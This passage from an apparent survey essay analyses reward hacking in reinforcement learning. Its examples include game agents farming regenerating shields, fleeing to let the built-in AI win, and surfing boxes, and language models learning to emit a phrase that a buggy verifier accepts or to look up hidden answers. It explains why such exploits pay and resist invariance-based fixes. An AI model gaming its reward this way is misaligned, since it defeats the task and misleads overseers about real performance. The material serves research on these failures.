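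OpenAI's explanation depends on where the targets lay, not on what the agent observed. Dharna and colleagues add that the boat would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been laid out a little differently or if the course had no lagoon. OpenAI did not report a fix, but it suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. These suggestions would replace or supplement the reward without changing what the agent observes.

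Completing NetHack, a dungeon exploration game, is too rare for an agent to learn from, as is finishing a Lego stack. Researchers therefore commonly use the game score as the reward. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of progressing.

Something similar happened in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which each learning agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's scripted computer player. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), who built it, gave each agent a list of numbers rather than images. The list covers the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of the units within the agent's sight. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lightweight copy of the benchmark, the default reward is one point for each point of health or shield removed,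 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, all scaled so that the total should not exceed 20.

In StarCraft, units of the Protoss race have shields that regenerate when the units aren't under attack. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to avoid killing these enemies. Instead, they let the shields recover and shot them down again, collecting the same points each time. The agents could observe the shields accurately. They needed to, because the strategy depends on how the shields really behave.

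When an exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour, further training can undo progress on the task. Skalse and colleagues mention experiments in which the implemented and true rewards rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses, while the implemented one keeps rising. Training would not put the same pressure on a network to abandon a rule that already labelled every star and moon correctly.

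Dharna and colleagues say the benchmark's developers patched the shield exploit, but don't describe the patch. The incentive seems to have survived in some form, because *SMAClite* notes that regeneration can still push the total above 20.

### Environments that allowed too much

The benchmark also offers a reward for victory alone, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which would make shield farming pointless. But early experiments without the intermediate rewards led to a different exploit. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's authors, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well until the team looked at the behaviour. The agents had learned to run out of the area where the software let them control their units. Control then passed to StarCraft's built-in computer player, which was good at fighting and won the battles for them.

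The flaw here was the rule about who controlled a unit outside the boundary. The reward for victory was sound, since the battles really were won. Samvelyan and colleagues changed the boundary logic, which is part of T, so that the built-in player could no longer step in. In ordinary StarCraft, an idle unit automatically fires back at an attacker. In the published benchmark, the developers also changed T by disabling this for the learning agents' units, so that the agents would have to work out tactics themselves.

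The best-known exploit of an environment comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams against each other among walls, ramps and movable boxes. The hiders received +1 at each step when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team received any reward during an opening phase in which only the hiders could move. The agents observed numerical data rather than images: the positions and velocities of visible objects and players, the sizes of boxes, and readings from 30 range sensors.

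The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. After 380 million games, the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb on top of the box and "surf" it to the shelter. The simulator allowed surfing because agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, and any box they were holding moved with them.

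Whether surfing counts as an exploit depends on what the designers wanted. It helped the seekers find the hiders, which was the stated aim, and Baker and colleagues include it among their six stages of emerging strategy. But they also list it among the unwanted behaviours caused by small inaccuracies in the environment. They do not report fixing the physics. The hiders countered surfing by learning to lock every box before building a shelter.

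Baker and colleagues also tested versions of the game with less randomness. The full version varied the size of the teams, the number and shape of the boxes, the starting positions and the walls, and all six stages appeared, including surfing. All six also appeared with one player on each side and seven boxes of fixed shape, as long as the walls and starting positions still varied. In versions without walls, only two to four stages appeared. Removing the walls changes what the agents can build as well as how much the world varies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness. The results do show that the exploit can appear despite a great deal of variation, none of which affected the rule that let an agent push itself along in mid-air.

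### A judge with one camera

The experiment in which a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object had a different kind of flaw. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to grasping the object, and the reward came from these choices. The camera showed the scene from a single angle, from which a hand in front of the object looked the same as a hand around it.

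The flaw in this case was in the evaluators' input, not the agent's. The evaluators relied on a visible sign that usually accompanies a grasp, much as a classifier relies on grass. The researchers addressed this by adding visual cues to help the evaluators judge depth. Changing the agent's sensors would not have reduced the reward for hovering while the evaluators still approved of it. Reward models learn from such judgements and can inherit this kind of mistake.

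### Exploits redescribed as features

A defender of premise 2 could reply that any exploit can be written as a feature. Let φ equal 1 if a boat's path contains the lagoon loop and 0 otherwise. Then φ is a property of the path that predicts the score, and the designer doesn't want the boat to rely on it.

An exploit can always be redescribed as a feature of the agent's path that predicts reward, but so can the intended strategy. In a race, for example, crossing the finish line is also a feature of the path that predicts reward. The redescription therefore doesn't explain what is wrong with the exploit.

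φ also has a different role from the grass. The grass is there before the classifier answers, and the classifier can ignore it and answer from the animal's shape. The boat creates φ by steering. Deleting φ from its observations would leave the loop worth 50, as in the race with random colours. To get rid of φ, the designer has to stop the boat from circling or stop paying it to circle, and both are changes to the task. The redescription is more useful when another network receives the whole path as its input and scores it, because φ is then an input to that network.

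### The agent that watched the flowers

Dharna and colleagues attribute two of their cases to the way observations were encoded. One is the hovering hand. The other, which is better evidence for premise 2, is an agent that Whidden trained to play the video game *Pokémon Red*. To encourage exploration, Whidden rewarded the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. The program compared each screen with a collection of shrunken screenshots. If it found no close match, it rewarded the agent and added the screen to the collection.

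The agent soon left its starting room, but then stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters walked about. These moving parts kept combining into new screens, and the program rewarded the agent for them. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined novelty-seeking agent that gets stuck in front of a television showing static. Dharna and colleagues say that the exploit required a reward for novelty, an environment with random animations and an agent that observes raw pixels. They argue that it would not have occurred if the agent's input had indicated only that flowers were present.

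This is a real dependence on pixels, but the agent's policy used the screen to choose actions, while the reward program used it to measure novelty. If someone had covered the flowers only in the policy's copy of the screen, standing in that part of town would still have earned reward, and the agent could have learned to find it by the surrounding buildings. Covering the flowers only in the reward program's copy would have removed most of the reward, even if the agent still saw them.

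Whidden fixed this by raising the reward function's threshold for novelty, so the animations no longer counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. Premise 2 therefore needs a qualification, because an exploit can depend on an irrelevant feature of the observations when the reward program takes them as input. Even then, making the policy ignore the feature does not remove the incentive. Dharna and colleagues also doubt that a more abstract description of the screen would fix the problem permanently, because the agent might find new ways to produce novelty in that description.

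### Where the reward ends and the environment begins

Dharna and colleagues call the line between reward flaws and environment flaws "necessarily fuzzy", and their cases show why. They class the StarCraft boundary exploit as an environment flaw because the developers changed the boundary, but say they would have called it a reward flaw if the developers had penalised crossing it instead. In an early version of hide-and-seek, the play area had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever. The designers fixed this by both enclosing the play area and penalising agents that left it.

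The mathematics blurs the line further. A reward can depend on the next state s′ as well as on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues average over the possible next states:

R(s, a) = Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′)

A change in the dynamics can therefore change R(s, a) even if nobody edits the reward code. They also find the usual distinction between gaming a reward and tampering with the mechanism that delivers it "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could prohibit tampering if the state recorded the effects of tampering. Krakovna and colleagues similarly treat simulator bugs as part of a misspecified task. In their example, a simulated robot was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to the designer's wrong assumptions about the physics.

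The case against premise 2 does not depend on a sharp line between R and T, because neither is an input to the policy. In the toy race, the designer could change R by rewarding only the first hit on the target, provided that the state records whether the boat has already hit it, or change T by stopping the target from reappearing. Under either repair, circling yields a reward of 1, and the best strategy is to hit the target once and then finish, for a total reward of 11. Both repairs work even if the boat's sensors stay the same.

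## How agents produce the data they learn from

Premise 3 is that the correlation exists in the data before learning begins. That was true for the pneumonia classifiers, but an agent starts without a dataset. It gathers data by acting, so correlations can appear, strengthen or vanish while it learns.

### A fixed average and a moving one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write the usual goal of supervised learning as

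minimise over θ: E_{Z∼D}[ ℓ(Z; θ) ]

Z is an example with its label, θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for wrong answers. The distribution of examples, D, does not depend on θ. An agent's expected return is also an average, but over trajectories τ, the sequences of states and actions that it goes through. If G(τ) is the return of a trajectory, then

J(θ) = E_{τ∼P_θ}[ G(τ) ]

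P_θ(τ) = p(s_1) · Π_t π_θ(a_t | s_t) · T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The policy π_θ helps to determine the probability of every trajectory. The gradients, which give the direction in which training adjusts θ, show how much this matters:

Supervised: E_{Z∼D}[ ∇ℓ(Z; θ) ]

Agent: E_{τ∼P_θ}[ G(τ) · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

Supervised training changes the loss on each example but not how often each example appears. For an agent, the reward code fixes the return G(τ) of each trajectory τ, so G(τ) does not depend on the agent's parameters θ. Training can therefore raise the average return only by making high-return trajectories more frequent, which changes the data the agent learns from.

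In the toy boat race, an untrained agent steering at random would seldom complete a tight circle, so a log of its first races would contain little evidence linking circling to reward. Once the agent was fully trained, its log would contain almost nothing but circling.

In defense of premise 3, R and T exist before training and determine what every possible policy would earn. In that sense, the loop was worth 50 before any boat found it. But the premise was meant to let developers look for suspicious correlations in advance, and to inspect an environment that way, they would have to work out where each policy leads. On a five-by-five floor, there are 4^25, or about 10^15, policies that pick one of four directions in each cell. Developers who searched such a set for high returns would be doing what training does.

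### A maze where location replaces the signal

An agent's policy can create a spurious correlation that was not there at the start. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this effect policy confounding in *Bad Habits*, and their main example is a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent first sees a green or purple signal, then must go right and enter the goal of the same colour. It receives a reward of +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for every step. It always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, although it can remember the signal.

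An agent that wanders at random has to remember the signal's colour to choose the correct goal, because it can't reliably infer the colour from its location. A trained agent may settle on two separate shortest paths, the upper one after a green signal and the lower one after a purple signal. Being on the upper path then means that the signal was green, so the agent can forget the signal and still always choose the correct goal from its location alone.

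The formal definition compares observing with intervening. Let Φ(s_t) be the part of the state that the agent's network retains. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s_t), a_t) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s_t)), a_t)

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The left side counts only states that the policy visits. The right side covers every state that looks the same under Φ, including those the policy never reaches. Suppose that Φ keeps only the location. For an agent at the green goal, the left side is +1, because the trained agent goes there only after a green signal. If someone sets the agent down at the green goal, the reward is +1 or −1 depending on the signal.

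Suau and colleagues tested this by adding ice to the middle of the maze after training, which pushes an agent between the upper and lower paths. An agent could also switch paths in the original maze, but the trained agent no longer did. They compared two standard algorithms over ten random seeds. PPO learns only from trajectories its current policy has just collected, whereas DQN also learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. PPO's return in the icy maze rose at first, then fell once the agent had settled on its paths. DQN remained optimal with and without ice.

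DQN kept its performance on ice when its buffer held the last 100,000 experiences, but its performance fell when the buffer held only the last 10,000. Nearly all of those 10,000 came from recent and very similar policies, which caused the drop.

They also switched the PPO agent's remembered signal from green to purple and measured how much its choice of action changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly affected the choice at the top right of the maze, where the agent has to decide. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared. The network had stopped using the right variable after its own behaviour made that variable redundant. Auditing the early data would not have revealed this, because the correlation did not exist yet.

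Policy confounding is therefore a case of an agent relying on a spurious feature, and it contradicts premise 3. But it is not an exploit, because the reward in the maze measures what the designer wants and the agent reaches the correct goal during training. Its habit works as well there as the intended rule, much as position did for the stars and moons.

### Wider data and smaller updates

If narrow experience causes the habit, broader experience should weaken it. Suau and colleagues found that DQN kept its performance on ice, even with the small buffer, if it continued exploring at a final rate of 0.1. PPO also kept its performance when a random action replaced the agent's choice 20 percent of the time.

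Noise was not enough in a second gridworld, Key2Door, where the agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor before opening a door at the other. During training, an agent near the door nearly always has the key, so it can learn to rely on its location and ignore the key. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives figures for a slightly different version, in which the agent can see whether it holds the key. The table shows what happens at location 6, beside the door, as the policy improves. The last two columns give the advantage of moving right, explained below.

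| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.6 | 0.931 | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.8 | 0.997 | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Because the agent has two possible actions, the first row describes random movement. Even an agent moving at random has the key 83 percent of the time when it reaches location 6. Much of this correlation comes from the layout of the corridor, so premise 3 is partly right here. Training then makes the correlation almost perfect. The high correlation before training may also explain why noise failed in Key2Door, since noise can only make the agent's movement more random.

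The advantage measures how much better an action is than the agent's average prospects:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. V(Φ(s)) is the average return over all situations that the network treats as the same. If the network ignores the key, V averages cases with and without it. Moving right at the door is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the policy, so training directly on Q gives the common case a large update every time. With the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)), the update for the common case shrinks to almost zero, while the rare failure without the key produces a large negative update. Suau proves that the advantage contains the factor 1 − P(s, a | Φ(s)), so it shrinks as a state-action pair becomes more common.

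In three gridworlds, again over ten seeds, agents trained on advantages did well both in the original environments and in altered ones that forced them off their usual paths. Agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. PPO failed in the icy maze even though it normally uses advantages. Suau's explanation is that most implementations rescale the advantages within each batch, which removes the effect. Agents trained with this rescaling did badly in the altered Key2Door.

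These are small environments built to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex ones. Neither the advantage nor the broader data would correct a wrong reward. They help the agent predict R in unfamiliar situations, but an agent with an exploit already predicts R well.

### A correlation that holds for one policy

A policy can also leave the conditions in which a correlation held. Laidlaw and colleagues define the correlation r between the implemented reward R and the true reward U as an average over the base policy's behaviour, so it contains no information about states that the base policy never reaches.

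The traffic simulator, where cars blocked the on-ramps to raise the average speed, shows why that matters. Suppose nine cars are on a highway and a tenth waits on the ramp. If it merges, all ten slow to 50 km/h. If it stays put, the nine drive at 60 km/h and the average across all ten is 54. Human drivers almost never wait on a ramp forever, so in ordinary traffic a higher average speed means shorter journeys. Once the trained cars hold back the traffic behind them, average speed and journey time rise together.

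Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound on the gain in U weakens as χ², the distance from the base policy, grows. For example, when r = 0.8, a policy that raises R by 0.4 standard deviations at a distance of 0.25 must raise U by at least 0.125. A policy that raises R by a full standard deviation at a distance of 4 has a lower bound of −0.25, so U may have fallen despite the larger gain in R. If a policy does something that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no finite lower bound.

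A penalty on distance from the base policy has to cover states as well as actions, because small differences in action can lead to large differences in data. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward puts weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step can still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The base policy's true reward was about −72,600, and training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward to −599,000. Training with the best χ² penalty on actions gave −74,800, slightly worse than the base policy, while the best χ² penalty on states and actions together gave −47,600.

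### Capability and sudden drops

Three of those environments came from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four settings: traffic, a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, diabetes treatment and the Atari game *Riverraid*. Some of the rewards gave the right goals the wrong weights. Others replaced a goal with something similar, such as speed in place of commuting time, or measured it in only part of the environment. The researchers then varied what they called optimisation power, meaning how large a range of policies the agent could effectively search. They mainly changed the size of the network, but also the training time, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations.

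In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell suddenly. When cars had to merge onto a highway, small networks learned to merge by slowing the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their car on the ramp. In the epidemic case, more testing gave the agent better information, but its true reward tended to fall slightly.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the flawed rewards were simply bad proxies. They took one checkpoint from very early in training and the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward, ran each policy 30 times, and correlated its proxy return with its true return. The correlation was lower at the later checkpoint, but in most cases still strongly positive. Only one task had a negative correlation, a traffic task whose proxy reward used speed in place of commuting time.

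Optimisation can lower the true return without breaking its correlation with the proxy within each policy's runs. For example, one policy's runs might have proxy and true returns of (10, 10) and (12, 12), while a more capable policy's runs have (20, 4) and (22, 6). The two returns are perfectly correlated within each policy, yet moving from the first policy to the second lowers the average true return from 11 to 5. A positive correlation in a trained agent's log is therefore no evidence that training helped, because the log describes only one policy and can't show how it compares with the earlier one.

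These results are from 2022 and concern networks far smaller than today's language models. Pan and colleagues warned that extrapolating trends would not catch every sudden change. *SimHack* (2026) reports more encouraging results on prediction. Its method learns from reference training runs how reward hacking develops, then simulates a planned run. The simulations reproduced the shifts in when hacking began as the researchers changed the model's size, the learning rate, the number of attempts or the order of the prompts. But the predictions depend on runs in which models had already generated data.

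### What exploration does to habits and exploits

Exploration helps correct habits based on spurious correlations, but it also helps agents find reward exploits. In the T-Maze, the rule "upper path, so green goal" is wrong away from the usual paths, and the reward correctly penalises it there. An agent that leaves those paths therefore learns to remember the signal. In the boat race, circling earns the reward the agent expects, so more experience of circling reinforces the strategy. If the agent has not yet found the loop, further exploration makes it more likely to do so.

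If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an exploit in each episode, it has about a 10 percent chance of finding it within 1,000 episodes. If wider exploration raises the chance per episode to 1 in 1,000, the chance over 1,000 episodes rises to 63 percent. Once the agent has found the exploit, ordinary training makes it use the exploit more often because the return is high.

Direct experimental evidence that exploration weakens habits comes only from gridworlds. The evidence that exploration uncovers exploits is more scattered. Game companies rely on exploration when they test their products. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used learning agents at Electronic Arts to cover more of each game, and found bugs and exploits in several types of game. A survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026),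 notes that an agent trained only to score may keep repeating one safe route, which is a poor way to test a game. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) addresses this for the hockey game *NHL26* by making the agents' behaviour more varied. It also tries to preserve their scoring, because the testers want to find exploits that score goals.

Experiments with language models offer some support. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let models play ten games of *Wordle* in a row with a memory of earlier games and a way to look up the hidden answer. Models often needed several games to discover the trick, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. They did this exploration within their working memory, without any training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, but a larger one with 7 billion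 did so only after supervised fine-tuning, and then cheated more often. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites arguments that whether an agent does honest work or uses an exploit depends on how complicated each one is and on the agent's ability to search.

None of these experiments varies only exploration while measuring both a habit and an exploit, so the asymmetry is inferred from separate results and from how each behavior earns reward.

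It also depends on the exploit earning more reward than the intended strategy. Agents sometimes get stuck on an exploit that earns less. In *SAGE* (2025), agents that were supposed to rewrite search queries often just copied them, which earned a decent reward and kept them from discovering better rewrites. The remedy combined a penalty for copying with prompts that encouraged new attempts, so in this case exploration helped the agents escape the exploit.

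Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, describe a similar trap in a set of small text-based worlds. In their boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow tile and averaged 9.43 on the visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the course and averaged 24.07. Neither model had trained on that reward, so the back-and-forth was not strictly an exploit, but it shows that looping can earn less reward than going round the course. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, the visible reward rose but the hidden measure of safety did not improve. They attribute this to models settling on a locally rewarding strategy before discovering the safe one. Prompts to explore and a bonus for more random choices did not solve the problem. Exploration can help only if the agent reaches the better strategy and that strategy earns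 more reward.

### Predictors that change their own data

The contrast with supervised learning weakens once a predictor is in use, because its predictions can change the outcomes. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions performative. They replace the fixed distribution D with D(θ), the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ, which they note can be read causally as the effect of do(θ). They treat reinforcement learning as a special case, in which the policy determines the distribution of visited states and actions.

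So predictors can produce their own data too, but they are not necessarily trained to influence it. Organisations usually respond to shifting data by retraining, which fits a new model to the data that appeared under the old one and ignores how the new model will change the data. If the data do not react too strongly to the model, and certain other conditions hold, repeated retraining settles at a *performatively stable* model, which has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

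Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature x is either 1 or −1, and the chance of heads is 1/2 + μx + εθx. The model predicts 1/2 + θx, and its loss is the squared error. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2 and x = 1, they compare as follows:

- The stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75, the true chance is 0.75, and the average loss is 0.1875.
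- The optimal model predicts 0.83, the true chance is 0.77, and the average loss is 0.1833.

The optimal model misstates the odds but still has the lower loss, because its exaggerated predictions make the coin easier to predict. Retraining would not find this model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stable models converge to the highest possible performative loss. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously, but they too converge to stability. An agent's training objective, by contrast, includes the effect of its behaviour on the data.

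A detail of the training procedure can affect whether a predictor exploits its influence over its own inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study learners that change the distribution of the inputs they receive. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues consider the second method a form of cheating if the designers wanted better predictions.

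In one minimal test, a learner predicts two random quantities, both zero on average. The best prediction for each is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. Population-based training was then added, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often gave up accuracy now for easier predictions later, even though the data source and loss function had not changed. In a simulated news service, adding population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also made it change its users faster.

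The second test shows a learner misled by a correlation that its own policy creates. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its previous move and is meant to maximise only the current reward. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at that step. But an agent that rarely changes its behaviour mostly collects examples of defection following defection, which earns −0.5, and cooperation following cooperation, which earns 0, so cooperation looks at least as good. In three of five runs, a standard algorithm (Q-learning) kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. As in the T-Maze, the policy had linked the current action to a state that the action did not cause, in this case the previous move.

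The objection therefore narrows the range of learners that premise 3 describes. Supervised learners that optimise over the consequences of their predictions face some of the same problems as agents, and the premise fails for them too. It is still a good description of a classifier trained once on a collection of photographs.

### Agents that learn from a fixed log

Offline reinforcement learning is the opposite exception. The agent learns from an existing log of past behaviour and collects no new data during training, so a developer can search the log for correlations in advance, as premise 3 requires.

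But the data in the log still depend on the policy that produced them. A log from a trained T-Maze agent would show green signals only with the upper path. An offline learner could not try the other combination to find out whether the signal or the location matters. Suau and colleagues cite evidence that agents trained passively on other agents' data tend to perform poorly, because some combinations of state and action are too rare in those data.

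A log can also contain the parts of an exploit without containing a complete example of it. Suppose some recorded boats hit the target and turned back towards the start, while others set out from the start and hit the target. If no boat circled for an entire race, the log contains no correlation between circling and a high score. An algorithm that estimates the value of individual moves could still combine these moves into a loop.

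Offline methods often keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour, which should discourage exploits that were never recorded. Laidlaw and colleagues leave open whether such methods would prevent reward hacking, because the usual problem in offline learning is limited data, whereas the problem they study is a wrong reward. If the recorded behaviour already includes a successful exploit, staying close to it offers little protection. If developers deploy the new policy, record its behaviour and train again, the data distribution starts to shift again. Perdomo and colleagues interpret retraining this way when they apply it to agents.

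Reinforcement learning on language models combines fixed and generated data. Developers can choose the prompts before training, so a cue in the prompts may correlate with one type of task from the start, as it did in *Spurious Tool Use*. Premise 3 holds for that cue. But the model writes the answers, so an answer that overwrites a test enters the data only after some model has produced it. Because one network handles every prompt, learning from that answer can also affect its behaviour on prompts where no such answer has appeared.

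## When the stable mechanism is the bug

Premise 4 is that the intended solution stays stable when the environment changes, but an exploit does not. The idea comes from causal statistics, where a relation that holds across many environments is evidence of causation. But an exploit does cause its reward, so a search for stable causes of reward may keep the exploit.

### Stability as evidence of causation

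Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider a target Y, a list of measured variables X_1 to X_p that might cause it, and data from several environments. They assume that some set S* of these variables determines Y in the same way in every environment e:

Y^e = g(X^e_{S*}, ε^e), with ε^e independent of X^e_{S*}

The function g and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, while the X variables can change in any way. So the distribution of Y given the variables in S* is also the same in every environment. The set of all direct causes of Y has this property, as long as nobody interferes with Y itself.

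Their method, invariant causal prediction, uses this property to search for causes. It tests every set S of variables and rejects the sets whose relation to Y differs between environments. It then keeps only the variables that all the surviving sets share:

S(ℰ) = ∩ { S : the distribution of Y given X_S is the same for every e in ℰ }

If each test has at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting a truly invariant set, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every variable the method keeps belongs to S*. With one environment it keeps nothing, because even the empty set passes the test. As long as the assumption holds, new environments can add causes to the list but not remove them.

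This search is impractical for photographs, where the measured variables are pixels and the causes are things like the shape of an animal. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, instead train a network to compute a representation Φ of the input, with a classifier w on top. If L^e is the average loss in environment e, the problem is:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e L^e(w ∘ Φ)

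subject to: for every e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss L^e than w

A single classifier must therefore be the best one in every environment at once. Suppose that cows stand on grass in 80 percent of the pictures from one country and 90 percent of those from another. The best weight to put on grass then differs between the countries, so a representation that includes grass breaks the constraint. Because the constrained problem is hard to solve, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty:

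minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ L^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w L^e(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ itself makes the prediction, and w is a dummy multiplier. If rescaling the predictions slightly would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty grows. λ sets how much weight invariance gets relative to accuracy.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* gives an example with three variables, where X_1 causes Y and Y causes X_2. The noise in X_1 and Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X_1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, while regressing it on X_2 alone gives 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, so only the relation with the cause is both useful and stable. Ordinary regression on both variables still relies mostly on X_2, and gives X_1 a weight of only 0.091 in the first environment and 0.048 in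 the second.

Both methods restrict changes in how Y depends on its causes. Peters and colleagues allow interventions on every variable except Y. Arjovsky and colleagues let the noise in Y vary, but require the expected value of Y given its causes to stay the same. This restriction is harmless when classifying cows, since moving a cow to a beach does not change what makes it a cow, but it matters more when Y is a reward.

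### Invariance for agents

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) applied the method to reinforcement learning in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. They study families of environments that look different but have the same underlying states, dynamics and reward function. Under their assumptions, an agent can safely ignore everything except the variables that determine the reward and the variables that influence those over time. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. The agent also needs their velocities, because these affect later positions and angles.

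*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) applied the constraint from invariant risk minimization to policies, requiring one rule for choosing actions from the representation to be optimal in all training domains. The resulting agents did better on unfamiliar versions of a control problem, a gridworld and a door-opening task. *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) measured regret, the shortfall from the best policy for each environment. In its simulation, worst-case regret in new environments was bounded for a policy that used only an invariant variable, but not for one that also used an unstable variable.

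These methods address a real weakness of agents, their reliance on irrelevant details of what they observe. But all three define success by the reward, so they favour whatever reliably earns R, and their guarantees do not cover the intended outcome U.

### A verifier that accepts a trick

Suppose a language model answers questions and a verifier, a program that checks each answer, pays the reward. Let C = 1 if the answer is correct. Because of a bug, the verifier also accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase. Let E = 1 if the phrase is present. The reward is then

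R = max(C, E)

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes such a flaw in a language model used as a verifier. The verifier tended to accept answers with a generic opening. After another model was trained against it, 94.26 percent of that model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

Suppose a team has logs from three sets of questions, which it treats as three environments. The share of correct answers and the share of answers with the phrase differ across the sets, and C and E are independent within each set.

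| Questions | P(C = 1) | P(E = 1) | P(R = 1) | P(R = 1 given C = 0) | P(R = 1 given E = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Invariant causal prediction tests four sets of variables. The empty set fails because the overall reward rate varies between environments. Correctness (C) alone fails because wrong answers earn the reward (R) 10, 40 or 70 percent of the time, depending on the environment. The phrase (E) alone fails because answers without it earn the reward 90, 60 or 30 percent of the time. Only C and E together pass, because the reward is always max(C, E). The method therefore correctly keeps both as causes of R.

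If only the frequency of the phrase had varied, the method would have identified the trick as a cause of reward and left out correctness. With 60 percent correct answers in every environment, answers without the phrase would earn the reward 60 percent of the time everywhere, so E alone would pass too. The two surviving sets would then be {E} and {C, E}, which share only E.

Suppose an agent answers correctly with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the three sets but can always add the phrase. Honest answers earn 0.6 on average, and the phrase earns 1 on every set. Using the phrase is optimal in all three environments, so it meets the condition that Sonar and colleagues set for an invariant policy. Honest answering is optimal in none of them. A penalty on uneven performance would also favour the phrase, because honest performance varies from 0.3 to 0.9 across the sets. Adding the phrase to a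 real attempt also earns 1, so the reward gives the agent no reason to make the attempt.

The example assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, that the phrase always works, and that the agent can produce it without penalty. If the phrase worked only half the time, it would earn 0.5 on average, which beats honest answers only on the hard questions. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted errors in the verifier for simple arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a false positive triggered by "python" cut the share of correct answers from 85.6 to 0.6 percent, but the model did not exploit a trigger that worked half the time.

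The causal analysis also requires a record of which answers were correct. A team with this record for every answer could reward correctness directly and would not need the analysis.

### A fourth environment without the flaw

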